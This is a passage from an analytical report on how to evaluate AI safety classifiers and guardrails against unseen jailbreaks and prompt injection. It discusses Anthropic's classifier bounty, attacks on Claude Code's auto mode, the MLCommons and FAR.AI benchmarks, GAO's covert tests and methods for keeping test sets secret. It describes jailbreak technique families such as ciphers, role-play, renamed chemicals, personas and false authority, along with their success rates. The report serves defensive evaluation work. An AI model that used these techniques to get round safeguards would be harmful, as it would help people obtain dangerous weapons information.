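Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case in which pre-release scores can be compared with a later public challenge. In the automated test before release, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Sharma and colleagues also found that no single prompt transformation produced answers to all ten test questions, which they took as a sign that the classifiers protect against universal jailbreaks. In the bug bounty, which used the stricter prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

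In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its safety classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's report on the challenge, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

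The 4.4% figure did not predict this. If each question were an independent attempt with a 4.4% chance of success, all eight would succeed about once in 70 billion tries. But participants could keep refining whatever worked on the early questions, and a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. The challenge tested whether anyone could find a single attack that works on all eight questions, which the share of successful attempts does not measure.

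The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. Attackers had used all of these techniques for years, and Anthropic's training process covered obfuscation and known jailbreak techniques, but the participants evidently found versions that the classifiers missed. An unseen set of entirely new attack families would therefore not have tested the weakness that mattered most here.

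The challenge doesn't measure a real-world failure rate either. Participants learned almost at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and update the system.

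Further testing exposed more weaknesses in the first-generation design, and Cunningham and colleagues compared it with three successors. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
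|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production system, with linear probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The order is encouraging, but the vulnerability counts are small. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the first-generation design, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different language models, and the team changed the questions and the bounty rules over time.

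The third system's good bounty result was soon outdated. Participants found no jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the program then found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result accurately described what its participants could do but did not predict the next group's success.

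An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate, which a detection rate does not measure. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that had worked on the first-generation design to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. A successful attacker may therefore get much worse help, and how much worse varies a lot between attacks.

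### A commissioned test and a targeted trial

A case from August 2026 shows the problem with forecasting from performance on unseen attacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to allow the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. The firm wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

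Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published a targeted attack on the same mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports success rates of 60% to 80% in a small sample. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) gives the counts behind these percentages. The main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two configurations of a second version succeeded in three of five and four of five.

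Chance cannot explain the difference, even with so few runs. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent tests, so the commissioned result is better treated as zero successes in 72 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% for attacks of the same type. The two ranges are far apart because the tests used different types of attack. Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Those attacks were unseen by the systems under test but not adapted to them, whereas Rehberger aimed his at this product.

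The commissioned test also provides little evidence about the classifier. When the firm ran the same attacks on the latest Claude models without auto mode or any other additional safeguard, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. A paired report on a classifier should include the success rate without it, so that readers can tell whether the test could have shown an effect.

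Anthropic's commissioned test did find a difference between products, with the same attacks succeeding 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Rehberger's result concerns Claude Code with Opus 5, so it doesn't establish whether the test ranked the two products correctly, but it does show that the 0.00% success rate did not predict how a skilled attacker would do. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger recommends running such agents in an isolated environment with limited network access instead of relying on the model's judgment.

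The auto-mode classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test, even without an attacker. Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped in production traffic. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a later independent evaluation, used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the extent of their permission was deliberately ambiguous. It found a significantly higher miss rate, largely because the classifier did not monitor file edits.

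### Whether performance on familiar data predicts performance on new data

Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect that test scores predict performance on other kinds of data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on images like their training data with their accuracy on images from other sources. The two were strongly correlated on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, and on satellite and wildlife photographs. The relationship held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for a set of medical tissue images.

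A safety classifier's rate on seen attacks does not always predict its rate on unseen ones, so buyers can learn more from both rates than from the seen rate alone. Fomin's four probes had almost identical scores in ordinary cross-validation but differed by nine points on held-out datasets. When every product scores around 99% on seen attacks, the remaining differences are too small to predict much. In Kang and colleagues' image experiments, stronger training raised the seen score but lowered the unseen one.

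In Young's comparison of nine guardrails, detection rates on public prompts are weakly related to detection rates on newly written ones. Using the midpoints of the detection ranges in the third section, the correlation is about 0.5, which could be chance with so few products. It rises to about 0.8 without the two guardrails that wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts. This is suggestive, but it is based on only seven products and a decision made after looking at the data. Among those seven, a detection rate ten points higher on public prompts corresponds, on average, to a rate only two or three points higher on new ones.

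In the image research, every model was tested on the same new pictures, and nobody chose them to cause errors in a particular model. An attacker, however, can choose different prompts for each classifier. The worst result the attacker can find is then what matters, and an average is a poor guide to it.

Suppose two classifiers both catch 60% of unseen attacks across ten equally common families. One catches 60% of each family, and the other catches everything from six families and nothing from the other four. An attacker who knows the weak families can use only those, and will always get past the second classifier on the first try, but will get past the other only 40% of the time. Real products may be closer to the second case, since the performance of Fomin's probes varied greatly from one held-out dataset to another. A vendor could make its detection rate for unseen attacks more useful by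 also publishing the lowest rate for any single family or dataset.

### Ranking products, forecasting failures and finding overfitting

The unseen detection rate is a better guide than the gap for ranking products (see the third section), but it is uncertain whether that ranking holds when people try to break them. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 harmful exchanges from testers whose work they had never used in training. On this fixed set, a probe combined with an external classifier worked better than the external classifier alone. The production system, which uses the combination, later had a lower rate of vulnerabilities than the system without a probe. This agrees with the fixed test, but one vulnerability against five is too small a difference to confirm the ranking. Two adaptive studies in the previous section ranked PIGuard and Prompt Guard in opposite orders, so a fixed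 test could not have predicted both results.

Forecasting a failure rate is the least justified use. A vendor could reasonably use the mixture formula for everyday traffic, where most attackers copy known jailbreaks, but only if people regularly labelled a random sample of prompts, including ones the classifier let through. The vendor could then estimate u and correct the forecast as attacks changed. For a determined attacker, the unseen rate is at best an upper limit on detection (see the previous section). A buyer who read the published scores that way would not have been surprised by the results of the February 2025 challenge or the August 2026 trial.

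The gap is most useful for detecting overfitting, because doing so requires no assumption about future attacks. A large gap on well-matched test sets shows that the classifier depends on features of the attacks it was trained on. A small or negative gap may mean that the unseen attacks were not new to the part of the system under test. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifiers did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones. They explain that the held-out prompts were new to the input classifier, but the output classifier received only the model's answers, which may have resembled its training data. The held-out jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers worse, and the researchers suspect that this made the answers look more suspicious.

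A vendor can also use the two figures to check whether a fix works beyond the attacks that prompted it. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack it and share some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks Apollo had withheld. The classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement was not limited to the shared attacks. However, Anthropic published only combined figures for the shared and withheld attacks, which show the miss rate falling from 12% to 7%. Separate miss rates would have shown how much larger the improvement was on the shared attacks.

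## How to build test sets that vendors cannot train on

A detection rate on unseen attacks is valid only if the attacks were not in the classifier's training data. An evaluator can ensure this for one test by writing new prompts, as Young did with his 145. But a vendor that publishes a paired report with every release needs a test set that stays unseen through repeated testing, and each test reveals some information about the set.

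### How a test set stops being unseen

The most obvious way for test prompts to reach vendors is publication. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point out that vendors can train on open prompts and tune their products against an open judge, the model that decides whether an answer is harmful. They cite BenchRisk, a project that assesses the reliability of benchmarks, for the finding that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. Vendors can also train on test prompts by accident, as the developers of Baszta did with almost all of one benchmark.

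Testing a hosted product also exposes the prompts, because they pass through the vendor's servers and the vendor can log them. The security company Gray Swan publishes a record of its safety tests, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. However, its benchmark of chemical-weapons jailbreaks covers 54 models, including closed ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the companies under test may have the items in their logs even if the items are not on the internet. An evaluator can ask a vendor to keep no logs, but cannot easily verify that it complies.

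Scores leak information even if the vendor never sees a prompt. Suppose a vendor trains 20 versions of a classifier, each of which catches 60% of unseen attacks on average, and an evaluator scores them all on the same 200 attacks. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will score about 66% by luck. A vendor that releases this version and reports its score overstates the unseen rate by about six points, even though it never trained on the test attacks.

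People and suppliers can also pass information about the test to vendors. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* invited outsiders to submit new jailbreaks for future releases of the benchmark, so anyone who submits one knows part of the test. One of the benchmark's authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models in the latest release are Google's. Nothing suggests that anyone passed on information, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

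An evaluator's tools may also overlap with the products under test. Maple and colleagues discovered after testing that the Qwen model that wrote the prompts for one of their attacks was also one of the eight models they tested. This probably worsened Qwen's result, since the attack may have suited that model especially well.

Responsible evaluators tell vendors about the weaknesses they find, and vendors then patch them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because providers patch the ones that circulate widely. Their organization, FAR.AI, gave leading AI companies an unredacted report on its own attacks before publication. An attack that a vendor has patched counts as seen for that vendor. If the evaluator reuses it, the score can rise even though the classifier is no better at detecting other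 attacks.

### Keeping the prompts secret

A common remedy is to publish a practice set and keep an official set private. AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, divides more than 24,000 prompts per language this way. This gives vendors material to work with, but the evaluator has to write and label twice as many prompts. Scoring a classifier on both halves would also produce a simple pair of results to report together. If both halves come from one pool, though, the official half tests only the weakest form of unseen performance, on new prompts from a familiar source. For a stronger test, the evaluator would have to reserve whole attack families for the official half.

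An evaluator can also withhold the names of the attacks. This stops a vendor from tuning its product to the particular techniques in the test, although the vendor can still train on every published jailbreak. It also prevents readers from seeing how the attacks differ from the vendor's training data, which a paired report is supposed to state. Giving the date when each attack first appeared would provide some of this information without identifying the attacks.

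When a test set is secret, a dishonest evaluator could drop the prompts that a favored product missed. To prevent this, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the set before testing. The hash is a short string computed from the file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives the same string. When the evaluator retires the set and releases it, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, but it does not stop a vendor from training on prompts it has obtained. An evaluator that hashes prompts one by one should add a random string to each before hashing, because otherwise a vendor could guess likely prompts, hash them and look for matches.

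Running the classifier on the evaluator's own machines prevents the vendor from logging the test prompts. MLCommons tested only models with downloadable weights, partly to control who kept the prompts and partly because the terms of hosted products may forbid adversarial testing. It evidently still relied on Together AI, a hosting company, since two of the ten models it selected dropped out when that company changed its offering. The test therefore sent prompts to a hosting company, though not to the models' developers.

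Leaving out closed products would exclude many of the most capable models. Vendors of stand-alone classifiers could more easily hand over a copy for testing. Prompt Guard, for example, has only 86 million parameters and runs on ordinary hardware. A linear probe is harder to hand over because it is useless without the main model. Vendors may also worry that a stolen copy would let attackers search for weaknesses offline.

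### A secret test in practice

MLCommons released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts from AILuminate's practice set on 12 models. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, then favored those that most models handled safely. Two reviewers chose 24 of the top 75 prompts in each of 11 harm categories, which gave 264 seed prompts. The team rewrote these with 12 known jailbreak techniques but left one technique out of the results because of a limitation in the automated judge.

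Across eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain seeds to 18.65% on the rewritten ones. MLCommons calls the difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers to attacked prompts

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have misunderstood some of the rewritten prompts, or the judge may have misunderstood the answers. Or they may have recognized the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained, as Granite Guardian did with the DeepInception template.

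The rate of unsafe answers also varied by type of attack. It was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, and 12.0% to 14.9% for encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text.

The Resilience Gap compares a plain harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak. A vendor may have trained on both, so it does not measure the gap between seen and unseen attacks. The seeds come from a public set, and MLCommons deliberately uses known classes of attack. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of plain requests, 6% of requests in jailbreaks it trained on, and 40% of requests in a new kind of jailbreak. A benchmark using only the familiar jailbreaks would show a Resilience Gap of one point, even though the model's attack success rate would be 34 points higher on unseen attacks than on seen ones.

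MLCommons publishes its taxonomy of attacks, its scoring rules, and each model's overall grade and gap. It withholds the names of the attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. Maple and colleagues say these details could help attackers, and that vendors could train on the prompts or tune their models to score well with the judge. The team also withholds each model's results by category of harm until it can attach proper margins of error.

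When the team compared the judge with human labels, the judge had labeled 16.4% of unsafe answers safe and 37.9% of safe answers unsafe. With those error rates, it would have labeled at least 37.9% of answers in the main test unsafe even if every answer had been safe, but it labeled only 18.65% unsafe. So the answers that people checked, which came from only 15 seeds, must have been harder to judge than those in the main test. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute percentages as precise, and outsiders cannot correct them because details of the judge are secret.

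### Replacing the prompts

An evaluator that uses each test set only once does not need to worry about what vendors learn from the test. It can write new attacks, test all products at about the same time, and then publish or discard the set. The drawback is the work of producing new attacks for each test. Gray Swan collects new attacks through public competitions and has paid more than $1 million in prizes across 19 of them. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times.

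Results from different rounds are also hard to compare. If a classifier catches 60% of 200 attacks in one round and 65% of 200 others in the next, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −4 to +14 points. The second set may also have been easier. MLCommons' average gap fell from 19.81 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues caution that the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed in between. An evaluator can reduce this problem by running one unchanged classifier in every round as a reference. MLCommons does something similar when it grades models, dividing each model's rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference model.

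With a date cutoff, the evaluator doesn't need to keep the test set secret, because it contains only attacks published after the vendor froze its training data. Anyone can check the publication dates, but the vendor has to disclose the freeze date and leave the classifier unchanged until the test, which is difficult to verify for a hosted product. The test set also has to be replaced the next time the vendor retrains, and a recent attack may still use old techniques.

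Regenerating prompts takes less work than writing every attack by hand. JBDistill, which Maple and colleagues mention as an example, regenerates its prompts to resist contamination. FAR.AI applied the same principle on a large scale in July 2026. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them instead of copying the original prompts. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for instance as a gap to fill in an invented document. Another 21 add elements such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 change the format, and 6 are follow-up messages. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

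The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker put together. It used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it first tried every combination on eight requests per domain, then tried the successful ones on 24 others, and ran only those that worked again on all 72. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

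| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figures for Grok and Gemini are averages over all the jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who stops at the first confirmed jailbreak in a given domain, which was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where the team found no universal jailbreak for either model when estimating costs.

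The most useful result for designing test sets is that random and expert attacks exposed largely the same weak points, although the expert's attacks succeeded much more often. Across the ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with a domain, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. An evaluator could therefore publish the rules for generating attacks, draw a new random sample for each test, and reasonably expect to rank the weak points as an expert would.

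The evidence covers only two models. With ten pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.98. Both pools also used the same 67 techniques, so their agreement is weak evidence about attacks outside that list. Random sampling greatly understates what a skilled attacker can do. For Grok, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

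A new random sample prevents vendors from memorizing the test, but they can still train on the techniques it uses. If a vendor trained on a million random combinations out of 100 million, about ten of the 1,000 test attacks would be exact matches. The other 990 would be new combinations of techniques the vendor knew. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers generate millions of combinations to improve their safeguards. A good score therefore shows that a vendor has covered known techniques thoroughly. FAR.AI intends the test to be used this way, calling it a minimal standard and saying that passing it does not make a model secure.

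The zeros in the table also don't rule out universal jailbreaks. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, the true share of universal jailbreaks could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the answers that people classed as successful jailbreaks. If they missed that share everywhere, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The sample that people checked contained no successful jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, so the judges' miss rate for those models is unknown.

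FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because searching separately for each of so many combinations would cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The $14,000 figure is an estimate for someone using FAR.AI's toolkit, and a different method might cost less.

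Unlike MLCommons, FAR.AI tested closed products through their APIs, so each company received the attacks on its own models. One round would have exposed a fixed secret test set. FAR.AI can draw new combinations of techniques, although the companies now know more about the techniques themselves.

### Limiting what repeated scores reveal

An evaluator that has to reuse a test set can limit what vendors learn from their scores. Machine-learning competitions face the same problem. On Kaggle, participants submit answers to the same test many times and see each score on a leaderboard.

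A participant who knows nothing about the task can still raise their score by using the results of repeated submissions. On a test with 1,000 prompts to label as attack or harmless, they could submit 500 lists of random labels, about half of which would score above 50% by chance. They could then keep those lists, reverse every label in the others, and give each prompt the majority label across all 500. These labels would be right on about 71% of the test prompts, but the same method would be right on only 50% of new ones. A vendor that submits a classifier instead of a list cannot set labels one at a time, but it exploits the same chance variation if it keeps every change that raises the score.

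Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose releasing a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. Applied to a classifier's miss rate, the procedure is:

1. Measure the new version's miss rate on the secret set.
2. If it is lower than the last released figure by more than a fixed step, release it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, repeat the last released figure.

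The first version always gets a score. With 200 attacks and a step of two percentage points, a series of submissions might go like this:

| Version | Miss rate on the secret set | Figure the vendor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 36.5% | 36% |
| 5 | 37.0% | 36% |
| 6 | 33.5% | 34% |

The vendor learns that versions 2, 3 and 5 were not clear improvements, but cannot tell whether they were slightly better or slightly worse. Each change lowers the figure by at least two points, so the figure can change only about 50 times, however many versions the vendor submits.

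Blum and Hardt prove that the released figure stays close to the true miss rate of the best version so far. With n test items and k submissions, the error is very likely to be at most a constant times

(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

The possible error depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm. Under Kaggle's approach, which mainly limited how often participants could submit and how precisely it reported scores, the possible error grows with the square root of k.

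The guarantee is too weak to help much with small test sets. If an evaluator uses a five-point step and wants to be 95% sure that the error stays within ten points over 100 submissions, the theorem requires about 40,000 test items. If the vendor had chosen all 100 versions before seeing any scores, a standard bound would require only 415. No jailbreak test described here has close to 40,000 independent attacks.

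These are worst-case figures, and the Ladder performed better in experiments. In a simulated attack on the leaderboard, Blum and Hardt found only a small bias. They also replayed real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the resulting leaderboard closely matched Kaggle's own. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, which suggests that ordinary participants do not always exploit their scores.

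A vendor could get around the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An evaluator should therefore treat a vendor, its subsidiaries and its contractors as a single participant.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a different approach, the reusable holdout. The evaluator compares performance on data the vendor has with performance on private data. If the two figures are within a set tolerance of each other, the evaluator confirms only that they are close. Otherwise, the evaluator releases the private figure with random noise added.

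Suppose the tolerance is five points. If a classifier catches 90% of the practice attacks and 88% of the private ones, the evaluator only confirms the vendor's figure. If it catches 95% and 70%, the evaluator might answer "71%". The vendor learns the private rate only when its own figure is misleading. Dwork and colleagues prove that the evaluator can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the private set, as long as the number of times the vendor turns out to have overfitted grows no faster than the square of that size.

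The reusable holdout works when the practice set and the private official set come from the same pool, because its proof assumes that all the data comes from one source. It would work badly if the private set contained unseen attack families. Most classifiers do worse on those even if the vendor has never overfitted to the private set, so nearly every answer would reveal the private rate and use up the allowance.

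A simpler option is for the evaluator to answer only yes or no, for example to whether a version catches at least 60% of unseen attacks. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes releasing only such answers, and Dwork and colleagues explain why they reveal little. Ten yes-or-no answers have at most 1,024 possible sequences. So if the test has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a wrong result for any version chosen in advance, that chance rises to at most about 0.1% for a version chosen after ten answers. Buyers need an actual rate, so the evaluator could give yes-or-no answers during development and publish a single numerical score for the version the vendor releases.

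### Testing through ordinary accounts

A vendor that recognizes an evaluator's account could apply stricter settings to it or block the attacks during the test. Evaluators can avoid this by testing covertly. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Investigators asked for help with planning a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing or removing content, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Within 12 hours, every platform had produced information that GAO considered feasible to use in an attack.

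*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with little knowledge of AI. They started with prewritten prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the research organization MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-up messages based on the answers and succeeded on all four. A test that used only the prewritten prompts would have given every platform a perfect score.

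OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and judged that three (less than 1%) fell short of its current policies. But GAO found that the information was viable for an attack. Evaluators who test through conversations should therefore score the whole conversation as well as each answer.

In a covert test, the vendor still receives the prompts but has no label that separates them from ordinary traffic. The main drawback is that such tests are slow and small. GAO tried one scenario on each platform, and the companies had changed their products by the time it published. It also did not say which result belonged to which company, so buyers cannot use the report to compare products. An outside tester cannot easily tell whether a classifier or the model's own training caused a refusal. Thousands of automated attacks from one account would attract attention, and private evaluators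 may break a product's terms of service.

### Secrecy, checking and custody

The more an evaluator hides, the harder its results are to check. A secret set could contain mislabeled prompts, too many variations on one template, or attacks that happen to suit a particular vendor. For instance, readers can dispute some of Young's labels only because he printed a few of his prompts. Publishing the whole set would settle such disputes but end its use as an unseen test. If the prompts are about weapons, publishing them could also help attackers.

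Giving the set to an independent custodian is a reasonable compromise. The custodian would store the attacks, run the classifiers, and let auditors examine the material without releasing it. It could publish a hash of the set and how many times each vendor had submitted a version of its classifier. Auditors would only need to check a sample. An auditor who relabeled 100 randomly chosen prompts and found no mistakes could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the set was mislabeled. If a vendor disputed a prompt, the custodian could show the vendor that prompt and replace it before the next round.

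Some evaluators have adopted parts of this arrangement. MLCommons reserves its complete records for authorized auditors and trusted researchers. So far, a member organization has reviewed the attack implementations, which is a weaker check than an outside review. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers. It also offers the report to leading AI developers, which helps them fix weaknesses but means those attacks are no longer unseen.

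A custodian should not have its own product in the test. In December 2026, Gray Swan added injection results for a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The company publishes an independence policy, but buyers have to place a lot of trust in an evaluator that uses a private test to score a product carrying its own name. GAO has no such conflict, but it investigates only occasionally and does not offer a testing service. A custodian that tested every release would need regular funding, and if vendors paid for the tests and could choose who ran them, the custodian would have a reason to make the tests easy.

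## Fields that already report known and unknown attacks separately

Antivirus vendors have submitted their products to outside laboratories since the 1990s. Two of those laboratories compared performance on malware from before and after a fixed date, one for about nine years and the other for about eleven. Both still test antivirus products but have dropped the comparison. Researchers who study fake voices, fake fingerprints and Android malware have used similar splits.

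### Virus Bulletin's RAP test

The British company Virus Bulletin certifies antivirus products under the name VB100. In 2009, a product earned the certificate by detecting everything on the WildList, a vetted list of malware in circulation, with no false alarms on a set of clean files. Vendors had time to check their products against the list beforehand, so the certificate measured performance on seen attacks. *VB100 April 2009* (Hawes, 2009) reports that a certified product from the company CA caught 100% of the WildList but only 49.9% of a set of trojans from the previous three months.

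Virus Bulletin introduced the RAP test ("reactive and proactive") in February 2009. According to Hawes (2009), in *VB RAP testing*, vendors submitted their products by a deadline and could not update them afterwards. Testers collected malware that first appeared in each of the three weeks before the deadline and in the week after it. Laboratories share most new malware with one another every day, so vendors could usually have obtained the earlier samples, whereas most of the later ones were new to them. The overall score was an average of the four detection rates:

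RAP score = (week −3 + week −2 + week −1 + week +1) ÷ 4

Three-quarters of the score came from malware the vendor could have seen. A hypothetical product that caught 95% of the malware from each of the first three weeks and 55% from the last would score 85%, the same as one that caught 85% every week. Virus Bulletin printed the four rates as bars beside the score, so readers could tell the two products apart.

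In the first large round, which covered 39 products, many products' detection rates fell slightly from week to week and then more after the deadline, as Hawes had predicted. But in earlier trials, many products had done worse on the oldest samples than on those from the week before the deadline, so a vendor that could have seen a sample had not necessarily added detection for it.

A later change to the test made the comparison harder to interpret. Under version 1.0 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*, testers used malware from the ten days on either side of the freeze and gave the earlier samples twice the weight of the later ones. They also kept products online for the earlier samples but offline for the later ones. Detection could therefore fall because the malware was new or because the product had lost its vendor's online services, and the figures did not separate the two causes.

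The last RAP scores are from April 2018, in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Comparative Review* (2018). The company's overview of its next set of rules, *VB100 methodology*, explains that the test had gradually become less relevant, that the combined score was hard to interpret, and that vendors could not dispute individual samples.

The replacement, the Diversity Test, gave a single detection rate on a wide range of malware and did not separate results by date. Vendors could dispute its samples, so the samples needed more careful checking. In June 2018 the company published no Diversity results because fewer than 750 of the 2,000 samples passed validation (Grooten, 2018, *VB100 certification report June 2018*).

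A more informative test later that year, Virus Bulletin (2018), covered 29 products, all of which caught at least 99.8% of the WildList. On 976 more varied samples, 27 products caught more than 98%, but the other two caught 65.3% and 41.2%. Those two had caught the whole WildList with no false alarms. The results on the varied samples added almost nothing for most products, but a buyer who had only the WildList results could not have identified the two bad ones.

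VB100 itself continues. Virus Bulletin (2025) plans to test participating products four times a year in 2026, with vendors paying to take part.

### AV-Comparatives' retrospective test

The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives had run a test on new malware since 2004, according to AV-Comparatives (2014). The last one on its list is AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2015), which worked like this:

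1. Testers froze 12 products as they stood on 3 March 2015 and kept them offline.
2. They collected 1,463 samples of widespread malware that first appeared shortly afterwards.
3. They had each product scan the samples.
4. They ran any sample that a scan had missed, to find out whether the product would block it because of its behavior.

Scores ranged from 47% to 99%, and AV-Comparatives gave lower awards to products with many false alarms. Emsisoft's score depended heavily on how user decisions were counted. It blocked 777 samples by itself, left the decision to the user for 667 and missed 19. AV-Comparatives gave half credit for the user's decisions, so Emsisoft scored 76%. It would have scored 99% with full credit and 53% with none. Scoring a safety classifier that has a "controversial" label, such as Qwen3Guard, also requires deciding how much credit that label gets.

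The length of the collection period also affects the detection rate. Kaspersky reported in a press release that its 2009 product detected 71% of more than 11,000 new malicious programs from the first week of a retrospective test, and 60% of nearly 46,000 from all four weeks. That implies about 57% for the last three weeks. Vendors later began to update their products more often, so AV-Comparatives collected malware over only about one day for its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012). It attributed that year's higher scores partly to the shorter period. Reports of detection rates on attacks published after a cutoff should therefore state how long after the cutoff the attacks appeared.

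These format changes make it hard to tell whether the test led vendors to improve their products. F-Secure's detection rate rose from 9% in an earlier test, according to a Kaspersky press release, to 93% in 2015, but by then the test covered a shorter period and included behavior blocking. AV-Comparatives did report that the behavioral part of the test had helped several vendors find bugs.

Critics objected mainly that the test was offline, which left out the protection many products get from the cloud by checking unfamiliar files against the vendor's servers. AV-Comparatives called the objection a "marketing excuse". It pointed out that many companies disable the cloud connection, and that cloud services mostly recognize malware the vendor has already listed. In June 2012, some products that relied heavily on the cloud still missed many samples from March. In 2015 the laboratory found only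 a few such cases, which it attributed mainly to using more widespread malware.

Both sides had a point. A customer with a working connection gets updates and cloud checks, so the offline score understated that customer's protection. But if the products had not been frozen, the test would partly have measured how fast vendors caught up. After another test, AV-Comparatives sent vendors the malicious files their products had missed, and 100 days later many of the products detected all of those files.

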